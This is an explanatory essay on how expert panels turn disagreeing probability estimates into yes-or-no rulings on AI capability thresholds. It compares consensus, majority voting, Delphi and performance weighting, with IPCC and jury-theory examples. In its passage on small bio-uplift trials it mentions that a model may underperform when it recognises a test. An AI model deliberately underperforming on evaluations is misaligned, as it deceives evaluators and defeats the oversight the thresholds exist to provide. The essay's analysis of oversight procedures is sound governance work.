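# How expert panels reach a verdict under deep uncertainty: consensus, voting, Delphi and performance weighting for AI risk thresholds

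## What the panel has to decide, and how a procedure can change the answer

An expert panel is a group of specialists whom a government, a company or an international body asks for a judgment that measurement alone cannot supply. Regulators ask panels whether a drug is safe enough to sell, and civil authorities ask them whether to evacuate people near a restless volcano. A panel on artificial intelligence may be asked whether a system has become so capable that its developer should stop training it. The members will have little evidence and will disagree about it, but whoever convened them needs a yes or a no. The panel therefore needs a procedure for combining its members' opinions into one answer, and different procedures can produce opposite answers from the same opinions.

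The European Union and the United Nations each have a scientific panel on AI, but for now the companies that build the most advanced systems mostly judge their own models, against rules they wrote. Those rules show what a panel would have to decide.

### A capability trigger, and why tests seldom settle it

A capability trigger is a defined level of AI capability that sets off a consequence once someone with authority declares that a model has reached it. The consequence may be a halt in training or something milder. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the level the company calls Critical, even if the company doesn't plan to release the model.

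Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary rulebook of the company that makes the Claude models, contains a trigger for the automation of AI research. The worry is that AI that speeds up AI research would bring on every other danger sooner. Anthropic will treat the trigger as reached if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it finds "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions. First, the company must observe or expect AI capabilities to advance at double the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Second, automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial share of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

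At double the pace, one year brings two years of ordinary progress. Because progress compounds, if an ordinary year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9, a year at double pace multiplies it by 81. This trigger leads to safeguards rather than a halt, including ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development and published risk reports with outside review.

Even when a definition includes a number, measurement may not settle whether the threshold has been met. In the autumn of 2026, staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks to try to settle the question. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on a composite of many tests had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, just below the trigger of 2, with a 95 per cent confidence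 interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. On the causal part of the definition, METR could only guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic kept out of the public version had "multiple plausible interpretations".

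Within a week, informed people had drawn different conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the public version of METR's findings and judged that Anthropic had already crossed the trigger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models had been low, but that those models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reported that Anthropic gave two answers on consecutive days. Its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A share-sale filing on 10 November said that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible,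 since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research, but a panel limited to a single yes-or-no answer would have had to choose between them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputed the 9 November decision and described such determinations as "vibes" that follow a round of data-gathering.

This case was unusually well studied. In other cases, the test itself is often the first problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that a version of the model scored within the range the company associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (models score too close to the maximum for it to tell them apart) and because the people the model was manipulating were simulated.

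Small samples are another difficulty. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, describe trials in which Anthropic measured how much its models helped people write biological protocols. The warning signal was a doubling of the score. One model raised the score 1.82 times and its successor 1.97 times, and the company judged the next model slightly less helpful than the second. The trials were small and had no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the dip may be noise. A model may also underperform when it recognises a test, so the dip may not reflect a real drop in capability.

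The wording of a threshold can also change the verdict. Anterola and colleagues calculate that Anthropic's models were improving at about 2.7 times their earlier rate when Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. That meets a rule that requires double the trend but falls well short of the rule they propose, which requires five times the trend for at least three months. They also note that Anthropic conceded in its Claude Opus 4.7 report that "many models already" met its trigger for novel biological and chemical weapons if the wording was taken literally. The company rejected that reading as a poor match for the risk it had in mind, and it revised the trigger in May (Anthropic, 2026). An expert who gives a low probability that a model has crossed a trigger may therefore doubt the model's ability or simply be reading the trigger strictly.

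The problem does not seem to be shrinking, either. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and in February 2026 it described its judgments on automated research as "more subjective than we would like". Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure.

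### Risk and deep uncertainty

Experts disagree about AI risk in ways that more data would not soon resolve. Economists and policy analysts have long had terms for this kind of problem. The American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where people can work out the odds, either by calculation, as with dice, or from a long record, as when an insurer counts fires among thousands of similar houses. Uncertainty covers cases too unlike any others to form such a record.

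Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, gave the idea of deep uncertainty its modern form in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They define it as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, which model describes the problem, what probabilities to put into it, or how to value the possible outcomes. Here the term means only that experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities, because those are the parts that affect an expert's estimate.

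Engineers can estimate the risk of a reactor accident by breaking it down into failures of pumps, valves and operators, putting a probability on each and combining them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that this works because engineers can list in advance the ways a reactor fails. No such list exists for general-purpose AI systems, which operate in open-ended settings, and for catastrophic risks both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the main parameters are in dispute. For AI-assisted biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues put the base rate of sophisticated modern attempts at effectively zero. Careful questioning can sharpen experts' estimates, but there are effectively no past attacks to check them against.

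When a panel must answer yes or no, its experts have good reason to give probabilities. Either answer implies a judgement about whether the probability is high enough to justify a halt, and that judgement is harder to criticise if the experts leave the number unstated. But a figure such as 15 per cent suggests a precision that nobody has, so the panel should publish the spread of its members' figures along with any summary.

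### From an estimate to a ruling

An estimate is a probability, such as a 30 per cent chance that the model has reached the trigger. A ruling is the panel's yes or no on whether it has. The bar is the probability at or above which the panel must rule yes. Without a bar, two members who both estimate 30 per cent can vote in opposite directions, one because 30 per cent is alarming and the other because it is less than half.

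The ruling can go wrong in two ways. In a needless halt, the panel rules yes about a model that has not crossed the trigger, and the developer loses time, money and whatever good the model would have done. In a missed halt, the panel rules no about a model that has crossed the trigger, and training continues without the protection the trigger was meant to provide. A panel can make either error rarer by moving the bar for ruling yes, but the other error then becomes more common.

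The right bar depends on how bad each error is. If p is the probability that the model has crossed the trigger, N is the harm from a needless halt, M is the harm from a missed one, and a correct ruling does no harm, then a yes has an expected harm of (1 − p) × N and a no has an expected harm of p × M. The two are equal when p = N / (N + M), and above that point a yes has the lower expected harm. A bar of 20 per cent therefore implies that a missed halt is four times as bad as a needless one.

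That ratio is a value judgment, and expertise in machine learning gives no special authority over it. Setting it also means accepting some needless halts, which is easy to forget after one has happened. If a panel rules yes whenever its estimate is 30 per cent, and its estimates are sound, it will halt seven harmless models for every three that have crossed the trigger.

Companies already make precautionary rulings of this sort. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI treated its GPT-5 model as having reached the company's High level for biological and chemical risk, even though it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model had done so. OpenAI attached no probability to the decision, so outsiders cannot tell how likely it thought it was that the model had reached that level.

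### Four procedures and three standards

In negotiated consensus, the members discuss and rewrite a draft until nobody objects to it. If objections remain, the panel makes no ruling and the default outcome set by its rules applies. In a majority vote with published dissents, each member votes yes or no, the larger side prevails, and the minority publishes its reasons beside the ruling, as dissenting judges do.

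The other two procedures combine members' estimates. In Delphi, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, an organiser asks each member for an anonymous estimate, shows everyone a summary of the group's answers and asks again. After a few rounds, the organiser combines the final estimates. Performance-weighted judgment is one of a family of formal methods called structured expert judgment, and its main version is the mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model. Experts first answer calibration questions, whose answers are known to the analyst but not to them. The estimates of those who do well then get more weight in an average.

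Accuracy would be the most important standard for comparing the four methods if anyone could observe it. But a ruling on a trigger can seldom be checked reliably, because a halt prevents anyone from seeing what the model would have gone on to do, and a year without incident after a "no" may be luck. Evidence on accuracy therefore has to come mostly from other kinds of question. Three further standards apply to the procedure itself.

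Speed is how quickly the panel gets from the question to a ruling. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September 2026, and its report on the next version is dated 9 November, ten weeks later. METR spent longer than that at the company just to gather and weigh evidence. A slow panel risks ruling on a model that has already been replaced.

Transparency means that an outsider can trace the ruling back to the members' opinions and reasons. It matters because a correct conclusion can be poorly supported. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February case that the risk from automated research was very low, it found that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion. Readers can make that criticism only if they can see the argument.

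The last standard is resistance to dominant members, meaning those who influence the result more than their knowledge warrants. Members can gain such influence through seniority, a loud voice or a refusal to give way. Where a procedure averages numbers, a member can also gain it without speaking, by submitting an extreme figure.

### Nine experts and one bar

Applying each procedure to the same hypothetical case allows a direct comparison. A panel of nine experts, A to I, must decide whether a new model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, training must stop. Each expert has studied the same file and privately written down the probability that the model has crossed the threshold.

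| Expert | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability (per cent) | 2 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 30 | 60 | 80 |

The experts and their numbers are invented, and the bar is assumed to be 20 per cent. Whether that is the right bar is a separate question, about how bad each of the two errors would be. Nobody in the example knows who is right. Expert I may have seen something the others missed, or may say 80 per cent about every new model.

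Later sections apply each procedure to these nine opinions. The rulings can differ because the procedures use different parts of the same information. A vote counts only which side of the bar each member is on, so H's 60 and G's 30 count equally, while an average also reflects how far each number is from the bar. Negotiation depends on what the most reluctant member will sign. Delphi lets members revise their numbers before they are combined, and Cooke's method keeps the numbers as they are but changes how much weight each expert gets.

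## Negotiated consensus

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science for governments since 1988, is the best-known United Nations body that works by negotiated consensus. Scientific panels on AI have borrowed from it, though so far they have written reports rather than ruled on capability triggers. Members who negotiate state the limit of what they will accept, which can be far from the opinion they would give in a vote.

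### What a signature means

Consensus can mean unanimity, where every member believes the text, but this is rare on hard questions. More often it means only that nobody objects, which is all that negotiated consensus requires. A member may doubt a sentence and still let it pass because the point seems too minor to dispute. Some bodies have a formal rule that a text circulated by an organiser takes effect unless someone objects before a deadline. The European Union's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), a regulation on its AI panel, requires the panel's voting rules to cover such a "silence procedure".

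"Broad consensus" is weaker still. The UN's scientific panel on AI uses the phrase for a report that no member has to endorse in full, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses it for the points that remained after several rounds of comment from conference participants. This works for a long document because a member can reject one part and still accept the rest, but it does not work for a ruling, which contains only one point to endorse.

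### How the IPCC drafts a report

Under the procedure set out by the IPCC (2013), governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and an elected bureau picks the authors, aiming for a range of views, regions and backgrounds. The authors write a first draft from the published literature. If a minority view among scientists has significant support, the authors must identify it and give the arguments for it.

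Other experts then review the draft, normally for eight weeks and never for less than six. The authors revise it, and governments and experts review the second draft for at least eight weeks. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who cannot be authors or reviewers of the same material, and they work with the authors on the final draft. Once the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so outsiders can see which objections the authors accepted or rejected.

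Governments endorse IPCC reports at one of three levels. They "accept" the long chapters, meaning they find them comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not argued over each line. They "adopt" some documents section by section. They "approve" line by line the Summary for Policymakers, the part most officials read, and must consult the lead authors to keep it consistent with the chapters. For the Synthesis Report, which draws a whole assessment together, the IPCC allows five to seven working days to get through a summary of five to ten pages and a longer text of thirty to fifty.

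A government can approve a report line by line without accepting everything in it. When governments approved the IPCC's report on 1.5 degrees of warming in 2018, the United States put on record that its approval was not an endorsement of all the findings. This is one of the examples that Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, collected in his 2025 talk *Aspiring to consensus*.

The IPCC (2013) tells members in its governing principles to use "all best endeavours to reach consensus". If they cannot agree on the content of a report, the report must explain the differing views and, on request, record who held them. In 2007, for example, a footnote recorded that Austria could not agree with a sentence on how much electricity nuclear power could supply by 2030. Skea also quotes a sentence from the 2014 assessment that shows how drafters word a text so that everyone will accept it. The sentence describes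 countries' emissions pledges as inconsistent with the cheaper routes to keeping warming below 2 degrees, but adds that they "do not preclude the option to meet this goal".

A panel can still approve a disputed report by recording the disagreement in a footnote, but a footnote can't settle a decision that has to go one way or the other. By May 2025 the IPCC had failed at three plenary meetings to agree on a timetable for its next assessment. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reports that the next attempt failed too. Some governments wanted the reports in time for a 2028 review under the Paris Agreement, and others wanted more time to read drafts. They settled on a stopgap that let work continue through 2026.

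An AI panel could and probably should drop the government stage, but it would struggle to keep the rest of the process. The two reviews alone take at least fourteen weeks, which is longer than the gap between Anthropic's last two Claude Mythos reports.

### Agreeing on a number instead of a text

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, applies the same idea to probabilities. The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed it at the University of Sheffield, and drug companies have used it to plan clinical trials. Each expert privately writes down a plausible range for an unknown quantity, then the values that split the range into equally likely parts. A facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers and shows all the curves to the group, and the experts explain why theirs differ. The facilitator then asks them to agree on a single curve, which should describe what a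 rational, impartial observer would believe after seeing the individual judgments and listening to the discussion. This curve need not match what any of the experts believes.

This last step is clever because an expert can agree to the observer's curve without pretending to have changed their mind. It would also suit a numerical trigger. For the first condition in Anthropic's definition of dramatic acceleration, the panel would estimate the ratio of the current pace of progress to the pace without AI's help. The share of the agreed curve at or above 2 would be the group's probability that the company had met the condition, which the panel could compare with the probability threshold.

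The procedure's weakness is that it does not specify how much weight the observer should give each expert. With the nine experts, an observer impressed by H and I might settle on 30 per cent, and one who thought them mistaken might settle on 12. If the threshold is 20 per cent, those figures lead to opposite verdicts, so a persuasive member or a careless facilitator could change the verdict. Still, SHELF keeps a record of the private judgments, and people can dispute an agreed figure of 12 per cent in a way that they cannot dispute an agreed adjective.

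### The case for agreement

The argument for consensus is partly evidential and partly political. The evidential part starts from the sound point that when people working independently reach the same answer, a good explanation is that the answer is true. Suppose nine experts, each working alone, would get a yes-or-no question right 70 per cent of the time, whichever answer is correct. Nine matching answers are then (0.7 / 0.3)⁹, or about 2,050, times as likely if the answer is right as if it is wrong. But if all nine took their view from the same source, so that they are right or wrong together, they count as one expert and the ratio falls to 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3.

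Nearly everything therefore depends on the next premise, that the panel's members are independent. Hulme's *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, a chapter on the IPCC, discusses three conditions that the philosopher Boaz Miller set for treating consensus as a sign of knowledge: shared standards of evidence, convergence between different lines of evidence, and social diversity among the parties. A panel on AI risk can include socially diverse members. Converging evidence is harder to get, because so much of what anyone knows about the most advanced models comes from the companies that build them. In the example, all nine experts read the same file. Shared standards are also in doubt when people disagree about how literally to read a definition, as they do with Anthropic's weapons trigger.

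Experts can also disagree when they have the same data. Hulme cites a 2018 experiment by Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues in which 29 teams of analysts used the same data on football referees to test whether players with darker skin got more red cards. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. If the organisers had asked all 29 teams to agree on one answer, they would presumably have got one, but readers would have learned less about how firm it was.

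This is the problem with the third premise, that agreement reached by negotiation is worth as much as agreement the experts bring with them. Hulme reports a distinction by the sociologist Steve Fuller between "accidental" consensus, in which people's separate beliefs happen to converge, and "essential" consensus, which they reach by deliberating. The calculation above applies only to accidental consensus. Deliberation helps in a different way, by letting members correct each other's mistakes and supply facts the others lack, although experiments on group discussion have found that people often fail to mention what only they know. Requiring the group to agree can undo this benefit. John Beatty and Alfred Moore, whom Hulme also cites, argue that such a rule encourages members to settle too early to protect the group's authority.

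The political argument for consensus is that governments and companies find a united panel harder to ignore. The IPCC's experience gives this some support. Its critics and defenders alike treat its consensus as the source of its authority, and Kevin Rudd, then Australia's prime minister, used that consensus in 2009 to attack opponents of climate policy as intellectually dishonest. But one credible dissenter is enough to damage authority that rests on unanimity. Hulme points out that courts and parliaments decide by majority, and that people mostly obey them because they accept the procedure. A panel may need unanimity if it has only its reputation to rely on, but it needs it much less if its ruling stops a training run under a law or a contract.

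### The sea-level range of 2007

The IPCC's fourth assessment is a hard case for the argument. Its 2007 summary projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The models behind that range covered the expansion of warming water, melting glaciers and the slow response of the great ice sheets. They left out the possibility that ice in Greenland and Antarctica would start to flow into the sea much faster, which scientists had recently observed in places but could not yet model. The summary labelled the range as excluding such changes, and its text stated that there was "no consensus on their magnitude".

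In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued that disclosure was not enough, because policymakers focus on the numbers they are given and the published numbers were misleading. New observations had made scientists less sure about the ice, yet the published range was narrower than in the 2001 assessment and its upper end was lower. The 2001 summary had also estimated what the West Antarctic ice sheet might contribute in later centuries. The 2007 summary gave no such estimate, although that ice sheet holds enough water to raise the sea by about 5 metres. Oppenheimer and colleagues noted that the IPCC could have asked ice experts for their probabilities, as researchers later did.

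They thought the fault was general and cited an older case as evidence. From 1974, assessments of the ozone layer relied on models that omitted certain chemical reactions, which most researchers had discounted. Some scientists worried about the omission, but the assessments played it down until 1985, when other researchers reported the ozone hole, which the missing reactions turned out to have caused.

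Solomon, Alley and colleagues (2008), who had been leading authors on the 2007 assessment, rejected this criticism in *A closer look at the IPCC report*. They called several of the critics' statements misleading and pointed to the qualifications in the summary's text. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2008) replied in *Response* that a caveat in the prose carries less weight than a number in a prominent table, and that people were already quoting the 59 centimetres without the caveat. The critics seem right on this point, since many readers came away with the wrong impression even though the IPCC authors had been honest.

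It is less clear whether consensus caused the problem. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012) interviewed people involved for *The Rapid Disintegration of Projections*, and none mentioned pressure to agree. The forecast was missing mainly because new data had discredited the old models before anybody had better ones. The way the IPCC had divided the chapters and chosen the writing teams made matters worse. When other IPCC authors did not agree on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, for instance, they published the full range of plausible values with probabilities. Oppenheimer co-wrote both the critique and this more forgiving study, which gives the study some extra weight.

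So the damage came from printing a number only if everyone can stand behind it, a habit that often goes with consensus but can be separated from it. This habit leaves out whatever the experts dispute, which here was the top of the range. By 2010, according to RealClimate (2010), a blog run by climate scientists, four broad assessments had concluded that sea level could rise by more than a metre by 2100. A panel with a bar of 20 per cent should worry about this habit more than most panels, because its ruling depends on possibilities that the majority of its members may think unlikely.

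### How the AI panels handle disagreement

The UN General Assembly appointed its 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026, with a mandate to document both consensus and disagreement. The panel published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) on 1 July. According to the report, members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Governments did not go through the report line by line, because the United Nations does not review or approve the panel's findings.

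The two co-chairs described the panel's work to the General Assembly in June, as recorded in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, said the members had split into seven working groups by theme, and everyone could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings. Each group had a volunteer facilitator with no extra say. All forty members met weekly, and a smaller editorial group, also open to any member, handled urgent decisions. These are sensible precautions against domination by a few. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and other co-chair, acknowledged the drawback of requiring agreement. She told the delegates that forty scientists who must agree "build toward the center", and that the delegates would receive "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

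The published disclaimer is weaker than Ressa's account might suggest. It describes the content as "a broad consensus" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The report has a section on questions the panel could not answer with confidence. One of these, which is close to the kind of question a trigger raises, is how far AI helps private groups to make biological weapons. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise required, but the extent of the danger remains poorly understood. Readers learn that the evidence is inadequate, but cannot tell whether the forty panel members agreed or were evenly split.

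In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object mainly to the panel smoothing over disagreement to present a "smoothed broad consensus". They ask the panel to publish the threshold that counts as consensus and how it treats minority positions. They also observe that the report's emphasis on the most advanced AI and on catastrophic risk matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, but they argue that readers cannot tell whether the emphasis reflects considered judgment or the choice of panel members.

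Part of the explanation is that nobody gave the panel any rules. Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries when the UN set the panel up, recounts in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on operating principles and passed a vague resolution instead. Oweke adds that four of the panel's forty members hold their main jobs at big American technology firms. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed AI companies. All this weakens the panel's claim to independence, on which the case for treating consensus as evidence relies, but it does not show that the findings are wrong.

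Other critics objected to the content of the agreement. The report's definition of AI describes systems that perceive, learn and act, and hardly mentions the people who build them. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, considers this a political choice, apparently made in an attempt to be neutral. Forty people may all accept wording because it leaves out whatever they would have disagreed about, so their agreement does not make it neutral.

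Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a separate assessment that began with the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Its rules are much clearer. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), written for the first edition, tells the chair to seek consensus among an advisory panel of government nominees. If that fails, the chair decides. Members who still disagree with the near-final text may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), notes that the advisers "provided technical feedback only".

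This arrangement always produces a text, and no adviser can block it. But it is hardly negotiated consensus, since the chair's opinion decides any serious dispute. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested a two-thirds majority, with dissents recorded in footnotes, as the fallback for the UN's annual report.

### Nine experts and a default

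Six of the nine experts, A to F, give estimates below the 20 per cent bar, and G, H and I give estimates above it. Suppose discussion moves nobody across the bar. If the rules require consensus to declare that the model has crossed the trigger, A to F object, the panel makes no ruling and training continues. If the rules require consensus to clear the model, G, H and I object and training stops. The experts hold the same views in both cases, so the outcome depends on the default, which somebody chose before the panel met.

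Under either version of the rule, one member's estimate in effect decides the outcome. If a declaration needs consensus, the panel halts training only when its lowest estimate, member A's 2 per cent, reaches the bar. If A reads every trigger too strictly, this panel will never halt anything, even if the other eight members say 95 per cent. If clearance needs consensus, the panel clears the model only when its highest estimate, member I's 80 per cent, falls below the bar. This panel will halt every new model if member I says 80 per cent about each one.

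Defaults would matter even on a panel of very good experts. If each of nine members independently had a 90 per cent chance of reaching the correct answer, all nine would reach it only 39 per cent of the time (0.9⁹). In nearly all other cases they would be divided, and the default would apply unless discussion led them to agree. Agreement is less likely when one side gains from the failure to reach it. Under the first rule, for example, A can get its preferred outcome by attending and declining to sign.

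The bar reflects a judgment about how bad each error would be, and either default can override that judgment without anyone defending the change. Whoever convenes the panel should therefore choose the default openly and give reasons for it, as for the bar. The usual alternative is to set a deadline and then switch to another procedure, but the choice of that procedure matters as much as the choice of default did. If the chair has the final say, a chair who thought like C would clear the model and one who thought like H would stop it. Under a two-thirds rule, the model would barely pass, because exactly six of the nine members are below the bar.

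### A sentence everyone can sign

Real panels seldom admit that they failed to agree, and this one would probably look for wording that all nine experts could accept, such as "It cannot be ruled out that the model has crossed the trigger." Expert A, at 2 per cent, can accept that, and so can Expert I, at 80 per cent. The sentence is true for any probability above zero, so nobody objects to it, but for the same reason it is useless as a ruling. The developer can read it as a failure to find anything and carry on, while a worried government can read it as a warning. Neither could learn from it that three of the nine experts thought the bar had been reached.

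More precise language is of limited help. On the IPCC's likelihood scale, "unlikely" means a probability of at most 33 per cent. A to G could sign a statement that the model is unlikely to have crossed the trigger, but H and I could not. Even if all nine signed, the statement would not show whether the probability was above or below the bar of 20 per cent, because "unlikely" covers both.

The phrase can be informative if numbers accompany it. In 2021 the IPCC returned to the ice sheets and wrote that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, under very high emissions, "cannot be ruled out due to deep uncertainty in ice-sheet processes". This gives the reader a figure, the conditions under which it applies and the reason for the doubt, far more than the 2007 table did. An AI panel could similarly print its nine estimates beneath the sentence, though this would reveal that it had not agreed.

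A simple way to find out whether an agreed phrase hides a split is to attach a consequence to it. If the rules required training to stop whenever the panel "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed the trigger, A would no longer sign.

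## Majority vote with published dissents

Majority voting prevents one member from deciding the outcome by refusing to sign, which can happen when a panel needs consensus. Each member has one vote, and an outvoted member can publish a dissent but can't block the ruling.

### What counts as a majority

A simple majority usually means that more members vote for a motion than against it, and absent members have no effect. A majority of all members is stricter because more than half of the whole panel must vote yes, so being absent has the same effect as voting no. If 40 members of a 60-member panel attend and vote 25 to 15 in favor, the motion passes by simple majority but falls short of the 31 votes needed for a majority of all members.

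A panel can require a supermajority, often two thirds, instead of a simple majority. It can also use a minority trigger, which lets fewer than half of the members, such as a third, bring about a consequence that the rest oppose.

### Why a majority can know more than its members

The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument for majorities in 1785, now called the Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose that every member has the same better-than-even chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and that members make mistakes independently. A majority is then more likely to be right than any single member, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the panel grows.

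For nine experts who are each right 70 per cent of the time, the chance that exactly k of them are right is C(9, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁹⁻ᵏ, where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k experts from nine. Adding the results for k = 5 to 9 gives 0.901, so the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. If each expert is right only 40 per cent of the time, however, the majority is right 27 per cent of the time, which is worse than asking one member at random.

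The assumption that experts' mistakes are unconnected is the one an AI panel is most likely to break. Its members read the same file, and many of them will have learned from the same papers. Suppose the file supports the right answer in 80 per cent of cases, and each expert then has an 80 per cent chance of answering correctly. In the other 20 per cent the file is misleading, and each expert's chance falls to 30 per cent. Each expert is still right 70 per cent of the time overall (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3), but the majority of nine is right only 80 per cent of the time. Three independent experts would do almost as well, at 78 per cent. A thousand experts with the same file would do no better than nine, because their majority would still nearly always be wrong when the file was misleading.

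*The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes* (1992), by the political scientist Krishna Ladha, shows that a majority can still do better than its average member when votes are correlated, as long as the average correlation is low enough, but that the majority's advantage shrinks as the correlation rises. In the example above, a correlation of only about 0.19 between any two experts' answers halves the majority's advantage over a single expert, from 20 points to 10. A convener with money to spend should therefore probably fund different evidence before adding more experts, for instance by letting some members run their own tests on the model.

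A single accuracy figure also does not distinguish needless halts from missed ones. Experts may be reluctant to vote for a halt when evidence is limited. Suppose each of the nine votes yes on 40 per cent of the models that have crossed the trigger and on 10 per cent of those that have not. Their votes are informative, because a yes is four times as likely for a dangerous model as for a harmless one. Yet if their votes are independent, a majority vote will halt only 27 per cent of the dangerous models and about one in 1,100 of the harmless ones.

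If three votes out of nine are enough, the same experts catch 77 per cent of the dangerous models and halt 5 per cent of the harmless ones. This trade-off is worthwhile if a missed halt is four times as bad as a needless one, unless dangerous models are very rare. But it depends on experts who rarely vote to halt harmless models. If each of them voted yes on 40 per cent of harmless models, the panel would halt 77 per cent of those too. Anyone choosing between a majority and a minority trigger is guessing which mistake the experts tend to make, and should base that guess on evidence.

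### Why a unanimity rule can backfire

Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) challenges the intuition that a serious step, such as a halt, should need a unanimous vote, as a criminal conviction does in American courts. The paper presents a mathematical model of a jury whose members consider when their votes would change the verdict.

In the model, each juror privately receives a piece of evidence that points to guilt or innocence and is usually, but not always, correct. Under a unanimity rule, a juror on a jury of nine whose evidence points to innocence changes the verdict only if the other eight all vote to convict. If those eight voted according to their evidence, eight pieces of evidence point to guilt and only one to innocence, so the juror should vote to convict. But every juror with evidence of innocence can reason the same way, and once they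 do, a vote to convict is no longer a reliable sign that the juror's evidence points to guilt. The model settles where jurors with evidence of innocence vote to convict just often enough that they gain nothing by switching.

Strategic voting can make unanimous juries much less accurate. Suppose each piece of evidence is correct 70 per cent of the time, guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, and jurors want to convict whenever guilt is more likely than not. In the model, if nine jurors must be unanimous to convict, those with evidence of innocence vote to convict about 77 per cent of the time. The jury convicts 20 per cent of innocent defendants and acquits 48 per cent of guilty ones, compared with 10 per cent for each under majority rule. If the jurors had voted according to their own evidence, a unanimous jury would have convicted about 2 in 100,000 innocent defendants. Feddersen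 and Pesendorfer also proved that as a jury grows, the rate of wrongful convictions approaches zero under majority rule or any fixed supermajority short of unanimity, but not under unanimity.

The result depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that jurors vote at the same time without sharing their evidence, and that failure to agree counts as an acquittal. It also assumes that they all want the same outcome, apply the same standard of proof and reason correctly about one another. Peter Coughlan, in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000), showed that the problem largely disappears if jurors with similar aims can take a straw poll first, because they then have good reason to reveal what they know.

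Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the theory with volunteers in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). Many participants voted to convict against their own evidence when the verdict had to be unanimous, as the theory predicts. But in the larger groups, unanimity still produced fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule.

Experts on a panel talk to each other, so the voting model is a poor forecast of what they would do. It is more useful as a warning about panels whose members read alone and then vote by email. On such a panel, an expert who doubts that an AI model has crossed the trigger may still vote for a halt, because they assume eight colleagues wouldn't all have voted yes without good grounds.

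### When the trigger has two conditions

Suppose that a trigger has two parts, so that training must stop if the model has a dangerous capability and its developer's safeguards are inadequate. The nine experts now disagree about both parts. (They needn't have the estimates they had before.)

| Experts | Dangerous capability? | Inadequate safeguards? | Both, so halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Yes | Yes | Yes |
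| Three | Yes | No | No |
| Three | No | Yes | No |
| Vote | Yes, 6 to 3 | Yes, 6 to 3 | No, 3 to 6 |

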